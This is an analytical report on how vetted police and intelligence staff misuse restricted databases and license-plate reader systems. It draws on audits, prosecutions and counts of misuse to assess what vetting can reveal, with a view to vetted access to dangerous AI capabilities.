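# Misuse of Restricted Search Systems by Vetted Staff, and What It Implies for Vetting Users of Dangerous AI Capabilities

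## What it means to misuse a system one is allowed to search

In August 2026, police in Kentucky arrested a patrol officer from the town of Shively who had allegedly used a license plate database to follow the mother of his child. The database records passing cars, and police departments pay the company Flock Safety to search it. According to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, he searched for her two vehicles 2,048 times between January and May. He allegedly entered a drug investigation as his reason, though she was not the subject of one.

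The officer had a genuine login and the system accepted every search, but the purpose of the searches was allegedly improper. This differs from hacking, in which an outsider steals or forges a way in. Such misuse occurs wherever people need records about others to do their work, including among police officers, pharmacists, tax officials, hospital staff and intelligence analysts. A credentialed insider is someone whose employer or licensing body has vetted them and given them a working login to a restricted system. Vetting means the checks made before access is granted, such as checks of identity, employment, criminal record, license and training. The authorized purpose is the reason for which the rules allow a search, and it is separate from permission to log in. An officer may hold a login to a driver database for thirty years, but each search still needs its own authorized purpose.

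Some AI developers have recently adopted a similar arrangement, known as vetted access, in which they give approved users capabilities that they withhold or filter for everyone else. These capabilities are useful in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones, so developers have to decide how much vetting reveals about what a person will do once they have access. Agencies that hold sensitive records have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their experience is documented in audits, prosecutions and inspectors' reports. The comparison is imperfect, since a database returns facts about a person and an AI model may help with almost anything, but the agencies have a longer record to study.

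### The chain of controls

Agencies cannot directly observe why someone runs a search, so they use several indirect controls. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sets out a typical series of these controls for American police. It covers, among other things, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database of wanted people, missing people and stolen property, and the index officers use to look up criminal histories. A newer version took effect in June 2026, but the changes described in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) do not alter the rules on screening or on reviewing logs.

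An agency must normally run state and national fingerprint checks before it gives anyone access. A felony conviction bars the applicant unless an official grants a variance. For misdemeanors, or arrests that led to no conviction, an official decides case by case. These checks show whether the applicant has a criminal record, but they can't identify later events that might lead someone to misuse the system, such as a marriage breaking up four years later. The FBI recommends that agencies repeat the checks but doesn't require it.

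Users are then trained and certified. Before they receive access, they must acknowledge in writing that they have read the rules of behavior and will follow them, and they renew the acknowledgment every year. This makes it hard for an officer to plead ignorance at a disciplinary hearing, but it doesn't ensure that the officer will obey the rules. In Minnesota, only certified users may lawfully search a shared database of crime incidents, but *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013), by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, found that police agencies had not always recorded test results accurately and that uncertified people had access as a result.

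A role-based login then matches an account to a job. The FBI asks for "least privilege", meaning that users can reach only what their assigned tasks require, and for a yearly review of who holds which privileges. This keeps a dispatcher away from the system's settings. It does little about searches inside the role, because a police role has to be wide. The head of Delaware's criminal justice information system made the point to reporters for the Associated Press' *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*, an investigation from 2016: no system could stop an officer from looking up an ex-wife's new boyfriend, since the boyfriend might turn up in a real case. Nor does a login always identify the person at the keyboard. One Indianapolis officer faces charges for allegedly using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, a case on the list in the Institute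 for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. (The institute is a law firm that sues cities over plate readers, so it has a side in the matter.)

Many systems next require users to enter a reason for the search, either as text or as a menu choice. The FBI requires a purpose code for criminal-history searches, and a fuller reason whenever an administrator asks for one. A false reason is useful evidence later, but a stated reason by itself establishes only what the user entered. The Institute for Justice reports that officers often give vague or inaccurate reasons in plate-reader systems, sometimes to avoid detection. A case code, which identifies a specific case in a separate record system, is harder to invent because a reviewer can open the case and check whether the person searched for appears in it.

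Some systems require a second person to approve a search before it runs. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that a federal statute has required this since 2024 when FBI staff search one store of foreign intelligence for information about Americans. But an approver who does not know the case has little to go on beyond what the searcher has written.

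The search log records who searched for what, when and for what stated reason. For criminal histories, the FBI also wants the log to identify the person who asked for the search and anyone who received the result secondhand. A complete log can prove that a search took place but not that the stated reason was the real one, and its length makes improper searches hard to find. A database administrator at the Illinois State Police told the Associated Press that if officers at one agency made 10,000 queries in a month, she had no way of knowing that any were improper unless someone complained.

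The FBI requires agencies to audit their logs of past searches every week for inappropriate or unusual activity, and advises them to keep the staff who administer access out of the audit. Audits are best at catching repeated searches. Two thousand searches for two license plates stand out once somebody looks, though WDRB reported that those in Shively were noticed only after the department had switched on a new auditing tool from Flock. A single search for a neighbor, with a plausible reason attached, is hard to tell from legitimate work. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor therefore thought that police chiefs were the best people to monitor searches, because they know who was on shift and what each employee was supposed to be doing.

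As a last safeguard, agencies can reprimand, suspend or dismiss an offender, and prosecutors can bring charges. These penalties deter misuse only to the extent that people expect to be caught and seriously punished. In Denver, the city's independent monitor reported that most of the 25 officers the police department punished for database misuse over ten years received at most a reprimand.

### Four kinds of misuse

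- Personal misuse is a search that someone runs for their own ends, such as tracking a former partner. A police sergeant in Akron, Ohio, who pleaded guilty to stalking his ex-girlfriend, had also searched for her mother, for men close to her and for students from a course he taught, prosecutors told the court.
- An over-broad official search is one that someone runs for work but that reaches more people, or rests on weaker grounds, than the rules allow. FBI staff ran "batch jobs", which put many search terms through in one action, so that one improper setting could produce a large number of violations.
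- Disclosure or sale of records happens when an insider passes the results to someone with no right to them. A Michigan State Police dispatcher, the Associated Press (2016) reported, admitted searching a confidential database dozens of times and selling personal information to attorneys.
- Use of access that should have ended is a failure of the login itself. In Minnesota about 20 people went on using the driver's license database after they had left their jobs, CBS News reported.

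These kinds sometimes overlap. San Jose police fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser, which is partly a personal favor and partly a disclosure. The more useful distinction is between people who know that a search is forbidden and people who think it is proper. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor counted a search as inappropriate whenever the user had invalid privileges or no permissible purpose, with or without malice. Its examples include police staff who used the incident database for gun permit checks, which were part of their work but not a use the statute allows. Justice Department lawyers traced many of the FBI's violations to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the search standard. Better training can plausibly reduce mistakes like these, but it is much less likely to stop an officer who knows a search is forbidden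 and enters "narcotics" as the reason anyway.

### Why the counts are poor

Nobody knows how common such misuse is. When the Associated Press investigated misuse of police databases in 2016, no agency tracked it nationally, and local departments did not have to report violations directly to the FBI. Its reporters requested records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. They found more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which misuse led to a firing, suspension or resignation, and more than 250 that led to a reprimand, counseling or lesser discipline. They called this tally an undercount. Some departments provided no records, and Florida reported about 400 violations involving its driver database over two years but did not include the allegations or the punishments.

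Agencies also count different things. *The California Attorney General's Office Says It's Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives California's first comprehensive figures, which show 143 violations of the rules for the state police network in 2017 and 22 employees who lost or left their jobs. But one investigation can produce many violations. Governing reported that in one year's California figures, the Chula Vista police department had the most violations in the state, 38, all from a single internal investigation. Glendale was second with 25, which its police attributed to an investigation of one individual. A department can top such a list because it has one bad employee, or because it investigated one employee thoroughly.

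The largest problem is that the detection rate, the share of all misuse that somebody discovers, is usually unknown. Only a few of the plate-reader cases that the Institute for Justice analyzed began with an internal investigation. Most surfaced because a victim went to the police, typically with a wider complaint of stalking, so victims who never suspected anything are missing from the list. The list also grows when people look harder. It had 14 cases in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and at least 47 by late August. Officers may have misused the system more over the summer, but Flock had also made its auditing tool compulsory, and reporters had started to go through the search logs that some departments publish. The count alone cannot show how much each of these contributed to the increase. The institute's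 broader collection, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), holds more than 200 incidents, but it includes wrongful traffic stops as well as stalking, so the two totals are not comparable.

Minnesota's records show how uncertain the detection rate can be. In fiscal year 2012, state investigations found that 88 police employees had misused the website for driver's license data. The legislative auditor later found from the log that over half of the 11,000 police users had made searches that looked questionable, either because they looked up people who shared their name or surname or because they searched disproportionately for one sex. Neither pattern proves misuse, since an officer may have a work reason to look up someone with the same surname. If all of those users had misused the system, the detection rate would be below 2 percent. If one in ten had, it would be about 16 percent, and any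 misusers whose searches fitted neither pattern would lower it further. Formal discipline was even rarer, with the state disclosing only a handful of cases for 2013 to 2015, according to MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016).

### Counts and rates

Unlike a count of cases, a rate of misuse needs a denominator, and the rate per user can differ greatly from the rate per search. The 88 known offenders in Minnesota made up 0.8 percent of the website's police users that year. Those users ran about 3.8 million searches. Nobody published the number of improper ones, but if each offender had made ten, the same conduct would have amounted to roughly one search in 4,300. An officer who made two thousand improper searches would count once in the rate per user and two thousand times in the rate per search.

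The rate of misuse per user is a better guide to how well vetting works than the rate per search, because vetting selects people. The rate per search is more useful for questions about the system's daily traffic. The rate per user also has to be given for a specific period. If 0.8 percent of users misused the system each year and nobody did so twice, about 16 percent of a stable workforce would have misused it after twenty years.

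A reliable rate of misuse per search requires reviewing every search or a fair sample, which is rare. The FBI's searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data come closest to meeting this requirement. Justice Department lawyers reviewed all of the roughly 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans in the year from April 2024, and found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. That rate measures noncompliance and is weak evidence of bad intent. Of the 127 searches, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, and 37 of those failed only because of a typing error.

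The number of searches used to calculate a compliance rate can be wrong too. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports 98.9 percent compliance, but only for searches that the FBI itself identified. In Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, critics who want to require court approval for such searches point to a filter tool that let agents pull up Americans' communications without the FBI treating this as a search. The FBI therefore did not count these searches, the Justice Department did not audit them, and its lawyers said they lacked the historical data to judge whether the searches were lawful. The FBI has also changed what it counts. Its yearly total fell from around 200,000 to 57,094 in 2023 after it switched from reporting searches to reporting roughly how many Americans it had searched for.

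## Police criminal-history and driver databases

During a traffic stop, an officer can learn a good deal about the driver from databases before approaching the car. The FBI's National Crime Information Center lists wanted and missing people, stolen property, sex offenders, suspected gang members and immigration violators. Local officers enter much of this information. The system handled about 14 million transactions a day in 2016, according to the Associated Press. States keep their own criminal histories, and their motor vehicle agencies hold the photograph, address, physical description and driving record of everyone with a driver's license or state identity card.

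State networks connect these files. In California, an officer at one terminal can use the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System (CLETS) to reach motor vehicle records, the FBI's files and a network that links police across the country. CLETS carried about 2.6 million messages a day in each direction in late 2024, according to the California Department of Justice's *Summary of April 8, 2025 CLETS Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025).

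A police force must be approved for CLETS before its staff can get access. The campus police of Rio Hondo College, in Los Angeles County, applied with one sworn officer and plans for 10 to 15. The state justice department's staff recommended full access, pending technical, security and administrative reviews, because state law entitles campus forces to use the network and the FBI had already issued this one an identifying code. Individual employees then go through fingerprint checks and training. Dispatchers, civilian staff and court employees get logins, as well as officers.

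Minnesota used to require different training for access to driver records, depending on which system staff used. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor found in 2013 that staff who used the systems of the Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, the state's investigation agency, had to take training, though it did not specifically cover the proper use of driver records. A separate website offered the same records to anyone with a login, from any computer with internet access. Civilian police staff had to take training before using the website, but sworn officers did not.

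The rules on why officers may search also give them broad discretion. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act lets police use driver records to carry out their functions, and Minnesota sets tighter limits mainly on photographs. This discretion makes sense because officers have to identify strangers quickly, but it also makes an improper search hard to prove.

### Counting from disciplinary records

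The Associated Press built its tally for 2013 to 2015 from disciplinary records. Besides the 575 or more punishments already described, it found over 90 cases in which an agency had imposed discipline that the records did not specify.

Romances and quarrels led to many of the searches. A marshal in Mancos, Colorado, had co-workers check the plates of any white pickup they came across because his girlfriend's other boyfriend drove one. A search log would presumably have listed the co-workers' logins and not his. A Phoenix officer looked up a neighbor during a long dispute. A Miami-Dade officer admitted checking dozens of colleagues and celebrities, including the basketball player LeBron James. Money was a less common motive. A retired New York sergeant got probation for selling FBI database records to a private investigator. Federal prosecutors charged a Georgia officer with taking a bribe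 to search for a license plate, in the case that reached the Supreme Court as *Van Buren v. United States*.

This tally includes only cases that somebody noticed, the agency investigated and recorded, and the state released, so it misses some at every step. Colorado disclosed about 35 violations but not the punishments, and Indiana listed 12 without any details. The FBI could not fill the gaps. It audits a sample of local departments every three years, but it relies on local agencies to deal with the violations they find.

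Some errors inflate the Associated Press total. The reporters counted officers who had looked up their own names for personal reasons, for example to check a car registration. Some employees were under investigation for several things, so the records did not always show whether database misuse was the reason for the punishment. California reported more than 75 suspensions, resignations and terminations but did not identify the officers, and one person may account for several. The Associated Press was probably still right to call its total an undercount, because these errors affect only discovered cases, and there are likely to be far more undiscovered ones.

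### Counting from the search log

In fiscal year 2012, Minnesota police used the driver website to look up over 1.4 million people, roughly a quarter of the population. The state's auditor first screened the search log for users who looked up people with their own name or searched disproportionately for one sex. This screen flagged more than half of the 11,000 users.

The auditor's staff also drew up a much shorter list of 79 users they classed as "very suspicious", according to the Associated Press' *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems*. Users were classed this way because they had run more than 500 searches in a month, or because at least 70 percent of their searches were for people of one sex. The staff gave the names to the state's driver and vehicle division to investigate.

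The figure of 88 confirmed misusers came instead from the division's files on its past investigations. Some of the 88 had looked for friends' addresses or for information about co-workers and relatives, according to the Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016). The state suspended 28 of them, some for as little as 15 days and others indefinitely, and sent 44 a letter. Their agencies fired two.

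The broad screen probably flagged many innocent people. The website's 3.8 million searches average about 345 per user. Suppose that one Minnesotan in a thousand shares an officer's surname and that the officer searches for people roughly at random. The chance of looking up at least one namesake in 345 searches is then 1 − 0.999³⁴⁵, or about 29 percent. For a surname held by one person in a hundred, it is 97 percent. If a single namesake was enough to flag a user, the screen would have flagged nearly every officer with a common surname such as Johnson. The test for one sex has a similar weakness, because an officer who works mainly on drunk driving will probably search mostly for men.

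The narrower screen, by contrast, would miss someone who looked up one former wife ten times in a year among several hundred ordinary searches, because that person would not come close to either threshold. It is good at finding heavy users with lopsided search habits, such as an employee of the state's natural resources department who had allegedly viewed thousands of driver records, nine in ten of them women's. The auditor told legislators that the log had supplied the evidence to fire and charge him, according to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes Evaluation Subcommittee* (2013).

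Those minutes also record that the auditor's staff had not determined whether the questionable searches were for work or were misuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) dropped this qualification in a 2016 post, which cited the audit as finding that more than half of the state's officers "had misused driver data".

### Why the two counts are so far apart

The Associated Press counted about 220 disciplined employees a year nationally. Minnesota, with about one-sixtieth of the country's population, had 88 confirmed misusers of one website in one year. If police everywhere had misused driver records and been caught at that rate, the national figure would have been around 5,000. This comparison is rough because half of the 88 received only a letter and Minnesota may have been looking unusually hard. But Minnesota disclosed only a handful of disciplinary cases for the next three years, so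 counts of confirmed misusers and counts of disciplinary cases differ even within one state.

The gap exists partly because the counts measure different things. A log search finds patterns, most of which have an innocent explanation that nobody has checked, while disciplinary records contain only proven or settled cases. To establish misuse, someone has to find out why the user ran the search, and in Minnesota that is the responsibility of the user's own employer. The public safety commissioner told legislators that her department "does not identify misuse". It identified the use of data and asked the officer's agency to look into it. A Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension policy also lets the agency decide whether an employee knowingly misused data.

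The arrangement fits the auditor's view that police chiefs are best placed to monitor searches. But an agency that finds a search improper has to discipline its own officer and may face a lawsuit, and one that investigates little will report few cases.

People who suspected that officers had looked them up could sue instead. In the best-known Minnesota suit, which came before the audit, a former police officer accused more than 140 officers of looking her up. By February 2013, Minneapolis, St. Paul and more than ten other municipalities had paid her a total of $1 million. She learned almost all of the officers' names only by suing and using the court's power to compel disclosure, according to the Star Tribune's *Minn. driver's license data snoopers are difficult to track*. In another case, 24 people sued Rock County and a former child-support officer who had run nearly 4,000 searches in four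 months.

Many later plaintiffs did badly. A former county commissioner alleged that police and government employees had looked up her and other politicians over ten years, in retaliation for her questions about county spending. Records she obtained showed that someone had also looked up her husband and daughter, sometimes at odd hours. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected her suit and several like it because the plaintiffs had not shown that the searches were unpermitted. Records of the searches were not enough, because the plaintiffs also had to prove their purpose, which only the searchers knew.

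### The Frankfurt search of August 2018

Investigators may also be unable to tell from a log who ran a search. On August 2, 2018, Seda Başay-Yıldız, a Frankfurt lawyer, received a fax threatening to kill her young daughter. It gave the child's name and the family's private address. Başay-Yıldız had represented the family of a man murdered by the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group, and the sender used the name "NSU 2.0". More than a hundred threats to politicians, lawyers and entertainers followed.

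About 90 minutes before the fax arrived, someone at a computer in Frankfurt's 1st police precinct ran 17 queries on her without an official reason. These details come from *The German state tries to cover its tracks in latest far-right trial* (2022), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, a far-left outlet that argues that the authorities protected the police. The queries ran under one officer's account, but six officers had access to the computer and none of them said they remembered who had used it, so the account identified the searcher no better than a shared one would have.

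Investigators seized the account holder's phone and found a chat group in which six police officers and a private person exchanged Nazi images. They long suspected a different officer at the precinct, who had reportedly given a false alibi. Membership in the chat group does not show who ran the search, and prosecutors charged no officer over it.

They charged a Berlin man instead, arguing that he had tricked police into reading out the information by posing as an official on the telephone, as DW's *German far-right 'NSU 2.0 trial' starts in Frankfurt* (2022) reported. He had allegedly impersonated a civil servant before. He denied getting the data this way, and several victims did not believe the theory. None of the six officers remembered an outside call. Experienced investigators said that such an extensive search was very unusual, and that police normally ran one after arresting somebody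 they could not identify. A later letter also included Başay-Yıldız's new address, which the authorities had classified as secret.

The court sentenced the man to five years and ten months in November 2022, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal in March 2024, according to the University of Marburg's *Trial at the LG Frankfurt against Alexander M. (2022)*. The verdict did not cover the police search, as a member of Hesse's state parliament later pointed out in a written question. The log entries would look the same whether an outsider used a careless officer's access by lying, as the prosecutors believed, or a vetted officer gave a family's address to someone who was threatening to kill a child, as the victims believed.

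Police in Hesse introduced spot checks of searches in February 2019. According to the German policing journal CILIP, they had 180 suspected cases of improper searching in 2018, and the number apparently rose steeply once the checks began. Some cases were attempts at far-right spying, and others came from curiosity, as when officers looked up the same woman 83 times in one evening. The increase is more likely to reflect better detection than worse behavior, although nobody measured the two separately. Spot checks do not establish who was at the keyboard, which is why a parliamentary question asked how far police stations had introduced fingerprint, face or hand-vein recognition for logging in.

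### State misuse reports in 2025 and 2026

California has one of the few systems in which police must report misuse every year. Agencies that use CLETS tell the state how many investigations they conducted, what they found and what discipline followed. EFF has collected these reports through public records requests, and the state justice department presented the 2024 figures in April 2025. The row for 2019 to 2022 is EFF's five-year totals minus its 2023 figures.

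| Period | Violations found | Resignations and firings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 143 | 22 |
| 2019 to 2022, four years together | about 360 | 77 |
| 2023 | 7,275 | 15 |
| 2024, provisional | 42 | 17 |

The number of violations varies widely from year to year, while the number of departures stays at roughly 15 to 22. Almost all of the 2023 spike came from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, where one investigation substantiated 6,789 violations. Its staff had used CLETS for background checks on applicants for concealed-carry permits, which the rules specifically forbid. These were official searches that were too broad, and the department responded by retraining its staff and changing its procedures. State officials acknowledged that other agencies had done the same.

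Departures are a better guide to serious personal misuse, though a steady number may only mean that agencies investigate about the same number of people each year. Losing a job also doesn't always end a police career. Redding's police department fired an officer accused of using CLETS to set up a traffic stop of his fiancée's former husband. A jury acquitted him, and he now works for another police department 30 miles away.

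The 2024 figures are also incomplete. By the end of February 2025, 1,086 agencies had reported and 611 had not, although about 300 more reports arrived by early April. All but 28 of the 1,086 said they had found no misuse. Large departments have also failed to report. San Francisco's police did not supply figures for 2023, and Los Angeles police once went seven years without filing any, according to Truthout's *California Authorities Are Failing to Track and Prevent Abuse of Police Databases*. EFF warns in *CLETS Misuse Data and Records 2019-2023* that the raw records contain errors and duplicates.

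Forty-two violations in a year is about one for every 23 million messages, given 2.6 million incoming messages a day. Many of those messages were probably not searches for people, but the rate is still hard to believe when Justice Department lawyers found a rate of 1.4 percent after reviewing every labeled FBI search for Americans. In California, violations come to light only when an agency chooses to investigate.

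California has begun to check more of the searches. In November 2025, the California Department of Justice's *Assembly Bill (AB) 1747 Purpose Code Audits* (2025) informed every agency on the network that all CLETS searches need a purpose code. State law now requires a reason even for searches that do not involve criminal histories. The department had also agreed to require retraining for users whom an agency finds to have misused the system. Purpose code audits should catch missing or implausible reasons, but not false reasons that sound plausible.

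Minnesota tightened its controls soon after the 2013 audit. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reported that by April 2014 police could access driver records only from dedicated computers on a secure network, had to state a purpose before viewing a photograph, and had to renew their certification every two years. The state also began random audits and introduced a tool to detect unusual patterns of use, though it still needed rules for deciding which patterns mattered.

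Minnesota law requires an independent audit of the driver system every two years, covering access controls, logging and discipline for misuse. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Department of Public Safety* (2025) found that the department got its first such audit in 2021, about a year late, and did not get one in 2023. The next audit, completed in September 2025, had three findings. The department called the audits time-intensive and costly and said it would work with legislators to make them less frequent.

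## License plate readers and officers who tracked people they knew

A driver database gives an officer someone's address, which rarely changes, so a single search may be enough. A license plate reader shows where a car has been, which changes every day. An officer who wants to follow a former partner therefore has a reason to keep searching, and several officers in recent cases allegedly searched thousands of times. Misuse on that scale is easy to spot, but only if someone reviews the search logs.

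### From camera to search result

Flock Safety put up its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. It now has more than 120,000 along roads in over 6,000 communities, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation from August 2026. The cameras photograph every passing car, and software reads the plate. They make about 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 60 for every person in the United States. Police departments, some homeowners' associations, and some apartment complexes lease the cameras, and Flock has about 140,000 active users. A department can open its cameras to other agencies and search theirs in return, so an officer in a small town may be able to follow a car across several states.

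An officer needs a login from the agency's leaders to run a search, and can search by plate number or by a description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Since December 2025 the officer has also had to choose an offense type from a menu (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*, Flock blog). Flock also asks officers, in its training guides, to enter a detailed reason, and since July 2025 agencies have been able to require a case code.

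The officer needs no warrant. The system shows where cameras recorded the car for as far back as the agency keeps its data, which was 30 days by default until August 2026. The officer can also add the car to a "hot list" to get an alert whenever a camera records it. The search log records each search and its stated reason.

### A police chief in Braselton, Georgia

The police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, broke up with his girlfriend in late 2023. He kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes of her arriving. She put up three cameras around her home, bought a device for finding hidden cameras and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. In July 2024, when she pressed him, he told her he had used a "Flock camera". He called it a lapse and promised not to look again.

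She believed him until she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs police departments have released under public records laws. She entered her plate and found that he had searched for her car hundreds of times over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Including searches for her teenage daughter's car, the total was roughly 600.

She did not feel safe complaining to the department he ran. In August 2025 she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge called the chief's conduct "concerning" but refused the order because she had no evidence that the stalking was continuing. The logs show that the searches stopped that month. The judge suggested that she go to the county sheriff, whose office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. Its agents arrested the chief that November on charges of stalking, harassment and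 misuse of license plate readers. He died in April 2026, before a trial, so no court tested the allegations.

The log had contained the evidence since the first search, but anyone in the department who noticed it would have had to report their own boss, who had worked in law enforcement for 20 years. Five days before the bureau announced his arrest, the town posted a photograph of him celebrating that anniversary with the mayor.

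### A patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky

A published log revealed the searches in Braselton. In Shively, an automated audit flagged the patrol officer's searches, 2,048 of which were allegedly for his child's mother. Flock already required users to select an offense from a menu when he started in January 2026, and he allegedly gave a drug investigation as his reason. Officials said the woman had no history of drug offenses.

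She obtained an order of protection because of his alleged threats. The order did not cut off his login, and KSL reported that 241 of the searches took place while the order was in force, between April 17 and May 6, or about 12 a day.

Flock had announced a tool for detecting this kind of pattern on April 16, the day before the order took effect, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). The tool was optional. Evidence of the Shively searches had existed since January, but the tool did not flag them until a Monday in late August, more than three months after the last one. The officer was in custody by Tuesday and faces five counts of official misconduct and five of unlawful access to a computer.

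### What officers enter as the reason

A reviewer can at least check a false claim of a drug investigation, but many searches are logged with much less detail. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, obtained the local police department's log and found that 85 percent of searches had a one-word reason, such as "drugs", and that less than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason.

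Virginia has tried to fix this with a law that, since July 2025, has required police to report the specific purposes of their searches and the type of offense in any criminal investigation. WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* reports an analysis by the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism of 200,000 searches from nearly 150 agencies, made between July and October of that year. Officers still entered abbreviations such as "T" and "TA", and for more than 1,800 searches they entered some variation on "suspicious".

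The clearest example comes from the day the law took effect. A driver in Norfolk fled from police and struck an officer with his car, and the officers pursuing him ran nearly 900 searches for the plate. Their reasons included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "NPD", "stolen" and "123". All of these searches were apparently legitimate, so a vague reason is poor evidence of misuse. The real problem with vague reasons is that they make improper searches look the same as proper ones. Counting searches for one plate is also not enough to find a stalker. To tell the Norfolk chase from stalking, a reviewer would need to see that a dozen officers were searching at once, after a 911 call.

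In Northampton County, one deputy ran more than 500 searches on over 100 plates, giving the reason as "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff agreed these reasons were too general but said the deputy worked on drug cases and was looking for buyers. His office audits its searches every month and has never referred a deputy for a violation. The sheriff's explanation is plausible, but an outsider with only the log can't confirm or refute it.

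Menus of search reasons have a weakness too, because every option on them is acceptable. The ACLU (2026) describes a filter that Flock introduced in June 2025 to block searches that state law forbids, such as those related to abortion in Illinois. Officers soon learned that the filter would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which in the ACLU's view just gave officers a list of permitted purposes. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labeling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

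### Counting the accused

The Washington Post reviewed police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Investigators said 26 of them had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In the other cases, the authorities did not always specify the target. Forty-six of the 50 cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products. Local news outlets had already covered many of the cases, and the Post's reporters confirmed more than a dozen others within two weeks.

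The Institute for Justice counts incidents instead of officers, using news reports and public records. Its database covers only incidents involving fixed cameras that are always on, but it also includes wrongful stops and unauthorized sharing of data between agencies. The database opened on August 12 with more than 140 incidents, according to the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). It had 170 two weeks later and 279 by early December. The institute's separate list of officers who tracked romantic interests had 90 entries by mid-November, about double its total in late August.

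*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in late August, though it has about 3 percent of the country's population. The high count may reflect stronger enforcement rather than worse officers. Georgia is one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a specific crime, and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation takes cases from local departments. Elsewhere the same conduct may end in a quiet resignation or no case at all, as with an Idaho sheriff whom the state could not prosecute.

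### How the cases came to light

The 90 entries on the Institute for Justice's list of romantic cases give some idea of who discovers this misuse. The first column of figures below uses only the institute's own descriptions of the cases. The second adds cases in which other news reports identify the source.

| How the case came to light | Institute's account | With other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's complaint or court filing | 5 | 5 |
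| Victim who looked up a plate in published logs | 2 | 3 |
| Reporters who noticed patterns in logs | 3 | 3 |
| Other inquiries by reporters | 2 | 2 |
| Audit of an unspecified kind | 6 | 7 |
| Flock's automated audit | 0 | 7 |
| Not stated | 72 | 63 |

The table is weak evidence for any ranking because most entries do not state how the case began. The institute's view that victims brought most cases to light may well be true of the older ones, but audits and reporters tended to uncover the cases since the summer. All seven cases in the row for Flock's tool come from Savannah and Bibb County in Georgia, and from Shively.

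Published logs have exposed only a few cases, but they matter because they can expose misuse even when a department has no interest in looking for it. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an officer's abuse found through the website Have I Been Flocked that he had allegedly searched for her. In Milwaukee, two people looked up their own plates on the site and found that an officer had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times. The police department later took Flock access away from most of its officers. A detective assigned to investigate that officer has also been charged with misconduct.

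Reporters can analyze the logs in bulk. Journalists at TCPalm, a Florida news outlet, noticed unusual patterns in one sheriff's log, which led to the arrest of a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A Washington Post reporter's findings prompted an investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana. Because agencies share cameras, one department's log can show another's searches. The Virginia reporters learned about the Norfolk chase from records that Mecklenburg County released.

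This kind of detection can miss misuse because many departments don't release their logs, and a victim is unlikely to check her plate unless she already suspects something. Braselton's chief, for example, was caught only after he gave himself away.

Colleagues sometimes know about the misuse as well. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes an affidavit about an officer in Orange City, Florida, who had an image of his ex-girlfriend's car on his screen. A fellow officer saw it and told him to stop because he could get in trouble, and he answered that he knew. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorized computer use and received five years of probation.

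### Flock's audit tool and the August 2026 changes

Flock's tool, Audit Assistance, scans an agency's searches and alerts its administrators to unusual ones, such as repeated searches for one vehicle, searches by off-duty officers and bursts of activity in the middle of the night. Techlicious adds the example of an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that the tool compares searches with the agency's normal use. That could be a weakness where misuse is common, because the misuse would be part of what counts as normal. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers cannot work around them, which also prevents outsiders from assessing them.

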